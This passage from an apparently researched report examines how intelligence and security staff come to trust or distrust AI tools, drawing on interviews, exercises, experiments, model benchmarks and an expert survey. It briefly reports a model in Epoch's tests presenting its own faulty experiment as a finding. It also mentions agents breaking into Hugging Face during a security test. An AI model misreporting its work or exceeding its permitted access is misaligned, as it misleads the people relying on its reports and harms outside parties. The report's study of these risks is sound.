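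The software had worked as its designers intended. The watchstander read its label as "this is probably a threat" when it meant "this might conceivably be a threat". On the Probability Yardstick, the first would be "likely" and the second at most a "remote chance". One sentence in a training course could have removed this epistemic ambiguity. Automation bias also played some part, since the evidence against the label was available on the ship. The harm was mostly to the people involved. The officer lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and the whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain it. The watchstander also became afraid to make firm calls.

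A less dramatic case comes from the eight interviews that Dorton and Stanley added at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Four of the interviewees worked in defence or intelligence, three in aviation and one in healthcare. One user gave up on a new AI search tool because it took "a liberal interpretation of Boolean Logic", whereas every older system had followed the operators AND, OR and NOT. Many people would welcome such a tool, since it may find relevant documents that a strict search would miss.

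An analyst has reasons to want her search terms applied strictly. If she searches for "mines AND port NOT coal" and gets nothing, she can report that no document in the collection fits that description. If the software treats her terms as hints, she learns much less from an empty result and cannot describe her search accurately in the audit record. An intelligence user in the same set of interviews lost trust in a tool that mixed primary and secondary sources without distinguishing them. When the user tried to filter out punditry, the tool did not respond as expected. This made it harder to meet the first US tradecraft standard, on describing the quality of sources.

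One team came to trust a detection tool after its first detection. The tool gave no output until it found something, so the team had assumed it was broken. They then began to use it extensively and no longer worried when it was silent. A single detection shows that the tool can work, but it doesn't show how many targets the tool misses.

Another user came to trust a tool with poor accuracy and many false alerts because it found things in more data than anyone could have read. "I had nothing to lose by using the tool," this person said. That is a good reason to prefer recall over precision, provided the team has time to check the false alerts and does not treat data the tool did not flag as cleared.

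### How other people affect trust in a tool

Dorton noticed that many stories involved someone other than the user. Most theories of trust in automation describe a dyad, the pair of user and machine, so he called influences from outside it "supradyadic". He found 27 of them in the 30 incidents. Seventeen occurred before the participant first used the tool, seven during use and three afterwards.

In the largest group of incidents, with ten cases, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped build the tool. One participant said the developers of a failed system knew the mathematics but could not translate it for the people who needed it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) examines the same gap between developers and workers outside the intelligence field, using 1,524 reports of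 incidents in 12 industry sectors.

Seven further cases were about the people who prepared the data. One participant described analysts who labelled training examples but were not allowed to record their confidence or answer "I don't know". Their profession's rules require them to state their uncertainty, but the labels used to train the model left it out.

While using an AI tool, four people gained or lost trust in it when someone who had not used it confirmed or disputed its output. In one case, a separate intelligence cell confirmed that a threat was in the area. Two lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on the tool and no longer knew the subject well enough to notice its mistakes. One trusted a tool more because a technician sat across the hallway.

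One incident involved software meant for quick estimates. Expert analysts took a month or longer to work out the proper answer. Newer staff passed the software's estimate to their superiors as fact, and the superiors had latched on to it by the time the experts arrived with a different and less satisfying range. Somebody then had to tell the superiors they were wrong. Hughes and colleagues had warned about this kind of anchoring based mostly on laboratory psychology, and this account describes it happening in a real office.

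Dorton wrote his proposal as a formula. In the usual view, a user's trust in a tool, in a given environment, is a function of the levels of *m* factors:

T ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ)

He adds *n* terms for the ways in which other people deal with the tool:

T ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

Dorton does not specify *f*, so the formula lists what may matter without predicting how much. He thinks it is probably still a gross oversimplification. He also raises the objection that careless labelling may simply signal that a tool will perform badly, in which case the ordinary theory already covers it. The objection could be stretched to the ten cases about development, since knowing who built a tool is also evidence of how good it is. It does not explain the case of the quick estimates, because that software was adequate for its purpose. But the expert in that case reported losing trust in "people's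 use of the tool", which is arguably not distrust of the AI.

The distinction may hardly matter to an agency. A minister who reads a paper on Tarsia depends on both the software and everyone who handled its output, and she cannot separate them. Dorton and other researchers have since extended this wider view in work with submariners. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that most research looks at trust too narrowly.

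### What staff did after losing trust

Some people checked their data and tools more. Dorton and Stanley retell the case of a team that went through every line of data before running its tool, which took a lot of effort and permanently changed how the team spent its time. Elsewhere, a reviewer began asking analysts to change one input to test whether the software was working. The analysts learned to include the test in their briefings when they knew this person would be reviewing them, so the safeguard may have depended on that reviewer staying in the post.

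One user spent hours a day combing through reports that an AI tool had returned, found little of use and turned to it less often. Staff using a different system protested when a new version with AI removed the raw data from their screens. They had relied on faint signals in that data to see what the software was missing. The designers put the data back.

A signals intelligence team kept using its tool as a "tipper", which alerts people that something may be worth examining, but stopped relying on it to identify what it had found. Of all these responses, this one comes closest to calibrated trust, because the team matched its reliance to the task. A mistaken identification can end up in a report, which is more serious than the few minutes someone loses to a mistaken tip.

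The other responses are harder to judge. Checking every line may have been prudent or wasteful, depending on how often the data was wrong, which the interviews did not measure. The user who dropped the search tool may have shown good sense or algorithm aversion. Trust could also return without evidence. One participant would have assumed that the developers had started from the earlier failures and done their due diligence.

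### The limits of remembered incidents

The opening question asks for a tool that people really trust or do not trust, so it leaves out the many tools they feel mildly about. It also favours dramatic events over slow changes, although the script allows for a series of events. The balance of gains and losses in such a sample therefore cannot show whether analysts in general trust AI.

Memory also distorts these accounts. Someone who rates her trust "before the incident" already knows how it ended and may remember doubts she did not have. She may also blame a tool's opacity for a mistake she would have made anyway. Coders record whether a factor appears in the story, so their counts reflect how people explain their change of mind, which may differ from what caused it.

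The absence of failures that nobody noticed is more serious. If triage software discards the one message about sea mines and no one ever finds it, the analyst has no incident to report, and her trust in the software may even grow. The worst cases are probably missing too, because the participants were people willing to talk and the papers went through official review before release.

Dorton and Stanley also defined AI broadly, as any technology that acts intelligently or simulates human thought, including systems that follow fixed rules. One of their examples had been in service since the 1980s, and the carrier's false alarm came from a programmed default. Findings about such tools apply only partly to language models, because staff can be warned of a default setting but not of every way a language model might misread a report.

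### Expert adoption and language models

*What's Informing Trust and Adoption?*, published in March 2026 in the same journal as Dorton and Harper's study, examines whether current cognitive models can support defence experts' adoption of AI. It questions the "rationalistic" approaches that defence organisations often use and favours studying adoption in the workplaces where people use the AI.

The older incidents give this argument some support. One team believed that a map colouring areas red, yellow and green was correct, but lost trust in it because they could not tell whether red meant "never go there" or "go there with extra care". A test of the map's accuracy would not have revealed this problem. Watching people at work can show why an expert rejected a tool, but not whether the expert was right to reject it.

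Nobody seems to have published a comparable incident study of intelligence staff using language models, and the closest parallels come from other fields. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) interviewed regular users of language models between May and September 2025 and asked for specific stories of trust lost or strengthened. Some people abandoned a tool when it became too much trouble, and others kept revising which tasks they would hand over. Intelligence staff had done both with older software.

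*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) relies less on memory. Its researchers put an AI agent into a security operations centre, recorded the alerts that analysts handled, conducted interviews and took field notes. One analyst valued the agent because it took over dull procedural work and left time for deeper work. Another needed to see how it reached its conclusions before trusting it more. When the agent went offline for maintenance, three analysts, including these two, asked when it would be back. They had come to rely on it, although at least one of them still wanted better grounds for trusting it. The study covered only six analysts, however, and three of them handled just eight of the recorded tickets between them.

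Language models also make incidents harder to collect. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that familiar grounds for trust, such as the origin of the data and the validation of the model, work for systems that describe the present situation. They help least with plans, predictions and assessments of an enemy's intentions, which nobody can verify in advance and people may dispute even afterwards. In many of the remembered incidents, someone found out whether the tool was right, as when the officer realised that the threat could not be there or the other intelligence cell confirmed one. Suppose a language model writes that Tarsia's admiral is bluffing, and the strait stays open. The model may have been right, or the admiral may have meant to close the strait and changed his mind. The analyst may never find out which, in which case she has no incident to report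 and no sound reason to trust the model any more or less than before.

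## Exercises and experiments on how people use AI advice in security decisions

An analyst who never learns whether an adversary was bluffing cannot know whether she was right to trust an AI model's advice. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a case, which lets them control the evidence and watch how people use it. The results are a useful check on interviews, in which people only describe how cautious they are. However, the stakes are never real, and the participants are often not analysts.

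### Senior officials in a mock election crisis

On 24 January 2024, Hughes and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a crisis as if it were happening. The 16 participants were senior officials from UK departments and agencies, and the crisis concerned the security of an election. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a classifier, software that sorts items into categories. The researchers invented the classifier and its outputs but kept both technically plausible.

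The officials scrutinised this material much harder than is usual for other sources. All were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. Only a minority asked how developers had trained and tested the model, or how it had performed in the past. The officials would have used its output to start an investigation or guide the search for more information, but not to take high-stakes action on that basis alone.

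They also had more confidence in AI's ability to spot events than in its ability to explain them. This makes sense because a reported event is often easier to check than an explanation. If a classifier flags 400 accounts for posting the same false closing time for polling stations, someone can open the accounts and look. If its output also attributes the posts to a foreign government trying to keep voters at home, looking at the accounts won't be enough to confirm that, and there may be few past cases with a confirmed culprit to test the software on.

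Some of the caution had less to do with evidence than with how little some officials knew about AI. Those who understood the technology led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One said they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision" because they knew so little about AI. In a real election, failing to decide would also have been a decision, because the polls would have closed on time whether or not officials had acted.

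The exercise can't show whether the officials were too cautious. Hughes and colleagues had no second group that received the same reports from a human agent, so they could compare the officials' scrutiny only with what is normal for other sources. The officials also had an audience, and may have been more cautious because they didn't want to look gullible for believing an AI.

### When one flag in a hundred is right

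Whether officials should wait for corroboration depends largely on how rare the software's target is. Suppose an agency holds 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 matter. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that matter | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

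The classifier labels 99 per cent of all messages correctly, but only about 1 per cent of its flags are right. The rare messages are so outnumbered that a small error rate on the ordinary ones produces a hundred false alarms for every true one.

The software is excellent for triage because linguists can read about 10,000 messages instead of a million and miss only one that matters. But it is useless as the sole grounds for action, because an official who ordered an arrest every time it flagged a message would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

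Corroboration quickly raises the odds that a flagged message matters. Suppose a second check examines only the flagged messages, with the same error rates as the classifier but independent errors. It will keep 98 of the 99 messages that matter and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so roughly half of the remaining flags will be right. A third independent check would leave 97 true flags and one false one. On the Probability Yardstick, the odds would rise from a "remote chance" to a "realistic possibility" and then to "almost certain". The officials were right to want corroboration in a case like this, though one extra source might not have been enough.

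The calculation fails if the checks make the same mistakes, which may happen when models are trained on the same material. A second model that repeated all 9,999 false alarms would not rule any of them out.

Waiting can also be the wrong choice. If analysts ran the same classifier on 1,000 messages from accounts they already suspected, and half the messages mattered, it would produce 495 true flags and five false ones, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right. If the polls open in six hours, a delay could do more harm than the few errors. A single rule for all AI flags will therefore be too strict for the suspect accounts or too lax for the million messages. Officials most need to know how many earlier flags in similar material turned out to be right.

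### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

A soldier watching for enemy aircraft may have only seconds to decide, whereas officials in a meeting can ask for more evidence. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites these accidents as a reason for testing how people respond to AI advice in a military task.

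They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the whole adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a set of identifying features. The test worked as follows:

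1. Participants did five practice rounds with clear images and no time limit, and learned after each round whether they were right.
2. They then did ten test rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. Something hid some or all of the aircraft's features.
3. After giving an answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In control rounds they got no recommendation.

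Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was human or AI, whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training. These combinations made eight kinds of advice, and the control brought the number of conditions to nine.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so if the advice was wrong as often as it was right, it would have contradicted the participant's first answer in about half the rounds. If people switched only when contradicted, they followed the advice in nearly half of those rounds, though it was no better than chance. They had no way of knowing this, and most had little reason to trust their own judgement, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing.

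Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points, for both AI and human advisers. Harder images raised it by about four points. Participants who got every practice round right switched after 18 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

The public also showed no general suspicion of AI. People followed the human more often than the AI when advisers had finished their training, but they followed the AI more often when advisers were still in training, perhaps because they expected an unfinished program to do better than a novice. The officials in the election exercise, by contrast, had held AI to a higher standard than other sources.

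### The curve that links AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, based on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners become confident before they know enough to see their mistakes. They measured AI background with an index that combined familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI), experience (whether they had written code or used AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions). The quiz was so hard that only 25 people answered both questions fully, so it counted for just a fifth of the index.

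The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose and then fell on every measure.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The coefficients that Horowitz and Kahn published allow a closer look at the bottom row. If *x* is a person's score on the index, the logarithm of the odds of switching changes by

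1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This formula peaks at a score of about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so on this model most people were on the rising part of the curve. The simple averages peak lower, near the average score of 0.22, so the turning point is uncertain. The figure of 16 per cent is also doubtful, because the formula gives it only for a score of 1. The highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, for which the formula gives about 19 per cent. The evidence that a little background increases reliance is fairly good, but the evidence for the fall in reliance among the best informed depends on a small number of people.

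Switching includes both correcting a wrong answer after good advice and abandoning a right answer after bad advice, so it is not the same as automation bias. People at the bottom of the index switched less, but this did not make them less accurate overall, because the advice was worthless on average.

A separate analysis of accuracy covers people who changed their answer, either from wrong to right after good advice or from right to wrong after bad advice. Among those who had done poorly during practice, the share who changed from wrong to right rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. Knowledge of AI may have helped them treat conflicting advice as a reason to look at the aircraft again.

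Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and have no reason to respond differently. The practice scores weaken that argument, because participants who did well in practice were generally less willing to switch, and a trained observer would do far better than chance. Professionals also answer for their mistakes, and in most intelligence work they have more than ten seconds. The experiment is better evidence about tired people doing an unfamiliar task quickly than about an analyst writing a paper on Tarsia.

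It does, however, cast doubt on a hope from the election exercise that senior officials might ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. Hughes and colleagues, who raised that possibility, also recommended giving officials basic briefings on AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, familiarity had the steepest rise of any measure. An official who has attended one briefing and read the news may grow more comfortable with AI without getting better at telling a good flag from a bad one. A briefing that worked through the million messages would probably be more useful than one on how neural networks learn.

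### A tool that shows its reasoning

Corroboration works only if someone can tell whether two reports are independent. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, describe a program called CISpaces that helps with this. They designed it with professional analysts. An analyst maps her argument, showing which claims support or undermine others. The software then finds sets of claims that are consistent with each other and presents each set as a hypothesis. It also records the source of every piece of information. This kind of AI is older and more transparent than a language model.

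In their running example, an analyst must explain an explosion at a pumping station and an outbreak of illness. Either gas or a bomb may have caused the explosion. The gas hypothesis explains the illness only by relying on a claim that emergency crews may be using local water supplies. The record of sources shows that this claim came from a year-old crisis report. Once the analyst rejects the claim, the gas hypothesis no longer explains the illness, so she knows what to investigate next, and a reviewer can follow every step of her reasoning.

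Six expert analysts from Britain and the United States evaluated the program. They watched a ten-minute video, then answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. Most of their answers were favourable. They liked being able to see a colleague's reasoning and thought the program would suit long-term projects and training. One raised the familiar problem of several reports repeating a single piece of information, which the record of sources could help expose.

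They complained mainly about time. One analyst thought drawing the maps would make the work take ten times as long, and "time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Analysts want AI because they are short of time, so they may not use a slow tool even if it is easy to check.

None of the six analysts used the program themselves, and the researchers did not plant a wrong answer in it to see whether the analysts would notice. Toniolo and colleagues measured whether the analysts expected to adopt the program, which is weak evidence of how far they would rely on it under pressure. They also tried to calculate what influenced the analysts' intentions. The result implied that the easier the program seemed to use, the less useful the analysts found it, an odd finding that the researchers attributed to the tiny sample. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the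 work.

### How reliable the models of late 2026 are

None of these three studies tested a language model, and the models have improved enormously since, so the people who doubted AI in 2023 might be out of date. AI has now performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest and helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites both achievements as a contrast to its own subject, how consistently leading models answer easy questions.

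The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions on tasks such as counting objects, reading signs and following simple rules. They kept a group only if at least three out of four people had answered its original question correctly without tools. They ran each question six times on 18 models, then estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a group, four per question.

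| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and rules | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

On a single try, all three models did better than the average person, who got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right. Nobody asked people to answer 16 times, so the second column has no human comparison. The questions were also harder for AI than most easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues picked ones that at least one leading model had got wrong earlier in the year. Models should make fewer errors on ordinary material, though perhaps not on the unusual cases that interest an agency most.

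For intelligence work, the pattern of errors matters more than the total. Fable was right 93.4 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, some of which it got wrong every time. As a result, it got 16 answers in a row right 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent if its mistakes had fallen at random. An analyst who checks an answer to one of the questions it always gets wrong by asking again will get the same mistake and may take it for confirmation.

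A different company's model may not help either. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, though they had little trouble with the other three. The second check in the million-message example was valuable because its errors were independent of the first's, which is not always true of language models from different developers.

Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Models miscounted objects, misjudged directions and lost track of partly hidden objects. Intelligence staff have tended to see counting as a safe job for a machine, and it may be for specialised software with a long test record. A general-purpose model is less dependable when counting ships moored side by side in a photograph. More computing time for reasoning does little to help. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort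 from high to low, its score for all 16 tries fell by 42 points on maths and rules but by only three on vision.

People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on images and worst on maths and logic. This is encouraging for human review, since a person looking at the photograph may catch the kind of mistake the model makes. It also suggests that reviewers should spend their time on images.

In 8 per cent of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail. Analysts have reason to worry about such errors, because if Tarsia's order for its yearly naval exercise contains one new line about live mines, a model might summarise the usual order and leave that line out.

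Readers cannot rely on the wording of an answer to warn them that it is wrong. When they were wrong, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative 39 per cent of the time, Google's 14 per cent and OpenAI's 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so readers cannot infer from a hedge how likely an answer is to be wrong.

### Tests on real research work

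A model's answers to short questions are weak evidence of whether it can write a paper. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round in October with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The group judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

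GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An intelligence model could make a similar mistake if it failed to open a fifth of the intercepts and reported that Tarsia's navy was not discussing mines. The report would look sound, so a reviewer would have to inspect the search to find the error.

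In November Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, but Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. An agency that chose a model for its rank on such an index would still have to review what the model wrote.

These results support the practitioners' doubts about unreviewed AI work, but they don't show that the tools are useless. A draft that meets 65 per cent of the requirements may save or waste a day, depending on how long it takes to find the 35 per cent it misses. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on those that required judgement, much as the officials trusted AI more to spot events than to explain them. Hong and colleagues dropped from the evaluation the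 task of making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work.

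## What surveys of national security professionals show

Interviews and experiments can show why people trust or doubt AI, but only a survey can show how many do. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American practitioners and experts roughly seventy questions. They conducted the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation.

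### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, about 32 per cent of those invited. IST offered each of them $150. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online. Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and the respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

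Few respondents were intelligence specialists. About 20 people, or 21 per cent of those with government experience, had served in the intelligence agencies. About 16 per cent, or at most 18 people, named intelligence as an area of expertise, compared with 55 per cent who named technology or technology policy.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report the intelligence specialists' answers separately. They added sections for experts in cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons, but asked everyone, including diplomats and technologists, the questions on intelligence analysis. Readers cannot work out the specialists' views from the totals. About 81 of the 111 respondents chose intelligence analysis and early warning as something AI could greatly help, and about 30 did not, so either group could have included all 18 specialists. Even a separate breakdown would be imprecise,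 since a random sample of 18 has a margin of error of up to 23 percentage points. The survey mostly provides evidence about people who read intelligence or make technology policy.

### What respondents expect AI to do for analysis

Those 81 people made up 73 per cent of the sample. Only cyber defence ranked higher, at 78 per cent, while scientific and military innovation came third, at 34 per cent. Asked later where AI offered the armed forces most, 61 per cent chose intelligence analysis and threat prediction.

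Respondents gave their reasons in written answers. One said that "an analyst today drowns in volume", much as Britain's intelligence chiefs had said two years earlier. Others expected AI to read open-source material that nobody has time for, connect reports that people would miss, and give earlier warning of a crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that respondents are confident AI will improve every phase of the intelligence cycle. However, nearly all the answers they quote are about sifting, connecting and warning, and none is about deciding what to ask.

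Respondents often attached conditions to these hopes. They warned of automation bias and of hallucination, in which a language model states falsehoods as fact, and they wanted a person to check the output. They disagreed about how much checking it would need. One thought AI could combine sources into a single picture far beyond human ability, while another would keep AI out of intelligence decisions altogether. The report describes most of the written answers on intelligence with phrases such as "a moderate number", so it is hard to tell how common each opinion was. The researchers used language models to help find themes in these answers and then read the full text themselves.

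The survey comes close to measuring how many respondents see AI as both indispensable and risky. It found that 39 per cent put "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" among their top three threats, alongside the 73 per cent who saw a large benefit for intelligence. The published totals do not show how many people gave both answers, but if everyone answered both questions, the overlap is between 12 and 39 per cent. More people may have worried about over-reliance, since each could name only three threats and 72 per cent chose adversaries' misuse of AI as one of them.

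### Forged evidence and exposed secrets

Adversaries can also use AI to corrupt what analysts and leaders read. Fifty-one per cent of respondents rated the threat of such information operations to national leaders' decisions as high or critical, including 17 per cent who rated it critical. Eight per cent rated it low and 10 per cent were unsure.

Respondents then ranked particular dangers, and three came out almost level:

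- influence campaigns that AI creates and adapts faster than anyone can counter them;
- forged intelligence products that sway policy in a crisis;
- a loss of confidence in intercepts and imagery as evidence.

A fake satellite photograph of mines on a Tarsian quay might persuade the minister to send escorts when there is no danger. Analysts who know how easily anyone can make such a picture may also hesitate to trust a real one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that in July 2026 Google briefly released a tool that let users create fake satellite images in Google Earth. Within a day, pictures appeared that purported to show fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal.

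Text has a similar problem. The report cites an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab into Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train models. In a year, the number of English-language items in the archive from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, grew from 37 to about 40,000. The investigators also got one openly available model to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. A model that has learned from a website may keep repeating its claims even after an agency blocks the site.

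About 87 per cent of respondents thought AI could infer sensitive information from open sources, the highest agreement on any intelligence question. This capability could be good or bad news, because software that works out British ship movements from sailors' social media posts could do the same with Tarsian sailors. A summary page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* lists the finding under risks but also describes it as AI's "top intelligence value".

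Only 6 per cent of respondents ranked this power of inference among the top three threats, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release on the survey. The release suggests that the mismatch may partly reflect a lack of technical expertise. A simpler possible explanation is that respondents understood the ability but still ranked it below biological weapons, or thought that it helped their own side.

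### Speed, safety and untested systems

Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether to develop AI faster or more safely. The largest group, 38 per cent, wanted a balance, while 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. The gap between safety and speed amounts to about three people in a sample of 111, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the results as slightly skewed toward caution. Strong support for safety was more common, at 12 per cent, than strong support for speed, at 2 per cent.

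Respondents agreed more about testing. About three-quarters rated the testing and evaluation of models four or five out of five for effectiveness against catastrophic risks. (The report gives the figure as 74 per cent in one place and 79 per cent in another, perhaps because one calculation leaves out people who were unsure.) In their written answers, respondents complained that the government had invested too little in testing for years and had no reliable way of its own to measure the most advanced models. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, treated this complaint as one of the survey's key findings. Nobody counted how many respondents made it, and the survey did not examine any agency's testing, but many respondents had worked in the departments they were describing.

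An analyst depends on such tests more than most officials do. The first US tradecraft standard requires her to describe the quality of her methods, and the rating that Hughes and colleagues proposed begins with a model's error rates. If the only error rates come from the company that sells the model, she has to vouch for figures that her agency cannot check. Some respondents distrusted those companies, and one wrote that their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". They held these views in the spring and early summer of 2026. Better models have arrived since, but an agency would need its own tests to know whether they still fail in this way.

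### How the 61 per cent figure works

The survey's press release opens with its most prominent finding, that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. The researchers compared each respondent's answers to two questions. The first asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. The second asked what chance of catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Respondents answered each question by choosing a range of percentages.

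Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. The numbers of people here follow from the published percentages.

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No comparable answer | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61 per cent is the 34 people in the first two rows. The nine whose answers fell in the same range are hard to classify, because someone who chose "1 to under 5 per cent" both times might put the risk at 2 per cent and accept up to 4. The method is also biased towards alarm at the bottom of the scale. The most common limit, chosen by 35 per cent of those who answered that question, was a risk below 1 per cent. If both questions used the same ranges, nobody with that limit could fall in the "lower" row,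 however small they thought the risk was.

Even if the 56 respondents had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 48 to 73 per cent, so it might not be a majority. The report's main results section explains the calculation accurately and gives the number of respondents, but elsewhere the report says that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit. Only 45 per cent of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit. The press release gives the 61 per cent figure without the number of respondents.

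Publicity for the survey changed the meaning of another figure. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, so there was little agreement. The press release reported this as "33% expected that scenario to occur". At the launch event, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen. Britain's Probability Yardstick classes 33 per cent as "unlikely", though a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI would still be alarming.

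### Losing control and getting a summary wrong

These fears are quite different from an analyst's worry about a faulty summary. Suppose a model summarizes an intercept about Tarsia's navy and leaves out the word "exercise". The minister reads that mine-laying has begun and sends escorts into the strait. The harm comes from people believing the summary, even though her officials could have switched the software off at any time. In the survey, loss of control means that AI operates outside human control with no way to regain it, which could happen even if the system's summaries were flawless.

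The evidence for the two problems also differs. An analyst can compare a summary with the original intercept, and an agency can count the errors in a thousand summaries, but estimates of the risk of losing control of AI have to rely largely on forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. Citations and human review help with bad summaries, while the risk of losing control calls for limits on what a system can do and access, so an agency might handle one problem well and the other badly.

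Intelligence leaders seem mostly concerned with the first problem. The Cipher Brief reported that they were considering how analysts should distinguish AI-enabled synthesis from human judgement, and what standards should govern AI-written content in finished intelligence. The journalist Klippenstein (2026) argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* that the US agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats and do not share the wider alarm about human extinction. Klippenstein agrees with the agencies, whose official positions may differ from what their staff believe.

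Nuclear warning combines the two worries. Of the 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons, 62 per cent put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks. The same share chose automation bias under time pressure, and 52 per cent chose limited transparency. An ordinary analytic error could lead to a catastrophe without any AI escaping control, because leaders might have only minutes to question it.

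The slow transfer of work from people to machines also makes AI both indispensable and risky. One respondent feared the loss of human skills and "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI." Two of the people Dorton interviewed had already seen colleagues lose skills in this way.

Opinions on control may have hardened since the survey closed on 15 July. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

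### The sample and the funder

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the survey's limits. They used a convenience sample, made up of people they could reach, and warn that it probably includes too many who see AI as an important policy issue. Of the respondents, 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and all were based in the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top of a list, and the 16 people interviewed may have given more socially acceptable answers. Many questions had fewer than 111 replies. The researchers present the results as a description of this group, without statistical tests.

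In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general go further, claiming that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". But sample size cannot prevent bias. Surveying a thousand people recruited through the same networks would give more precise figures with the same bias.

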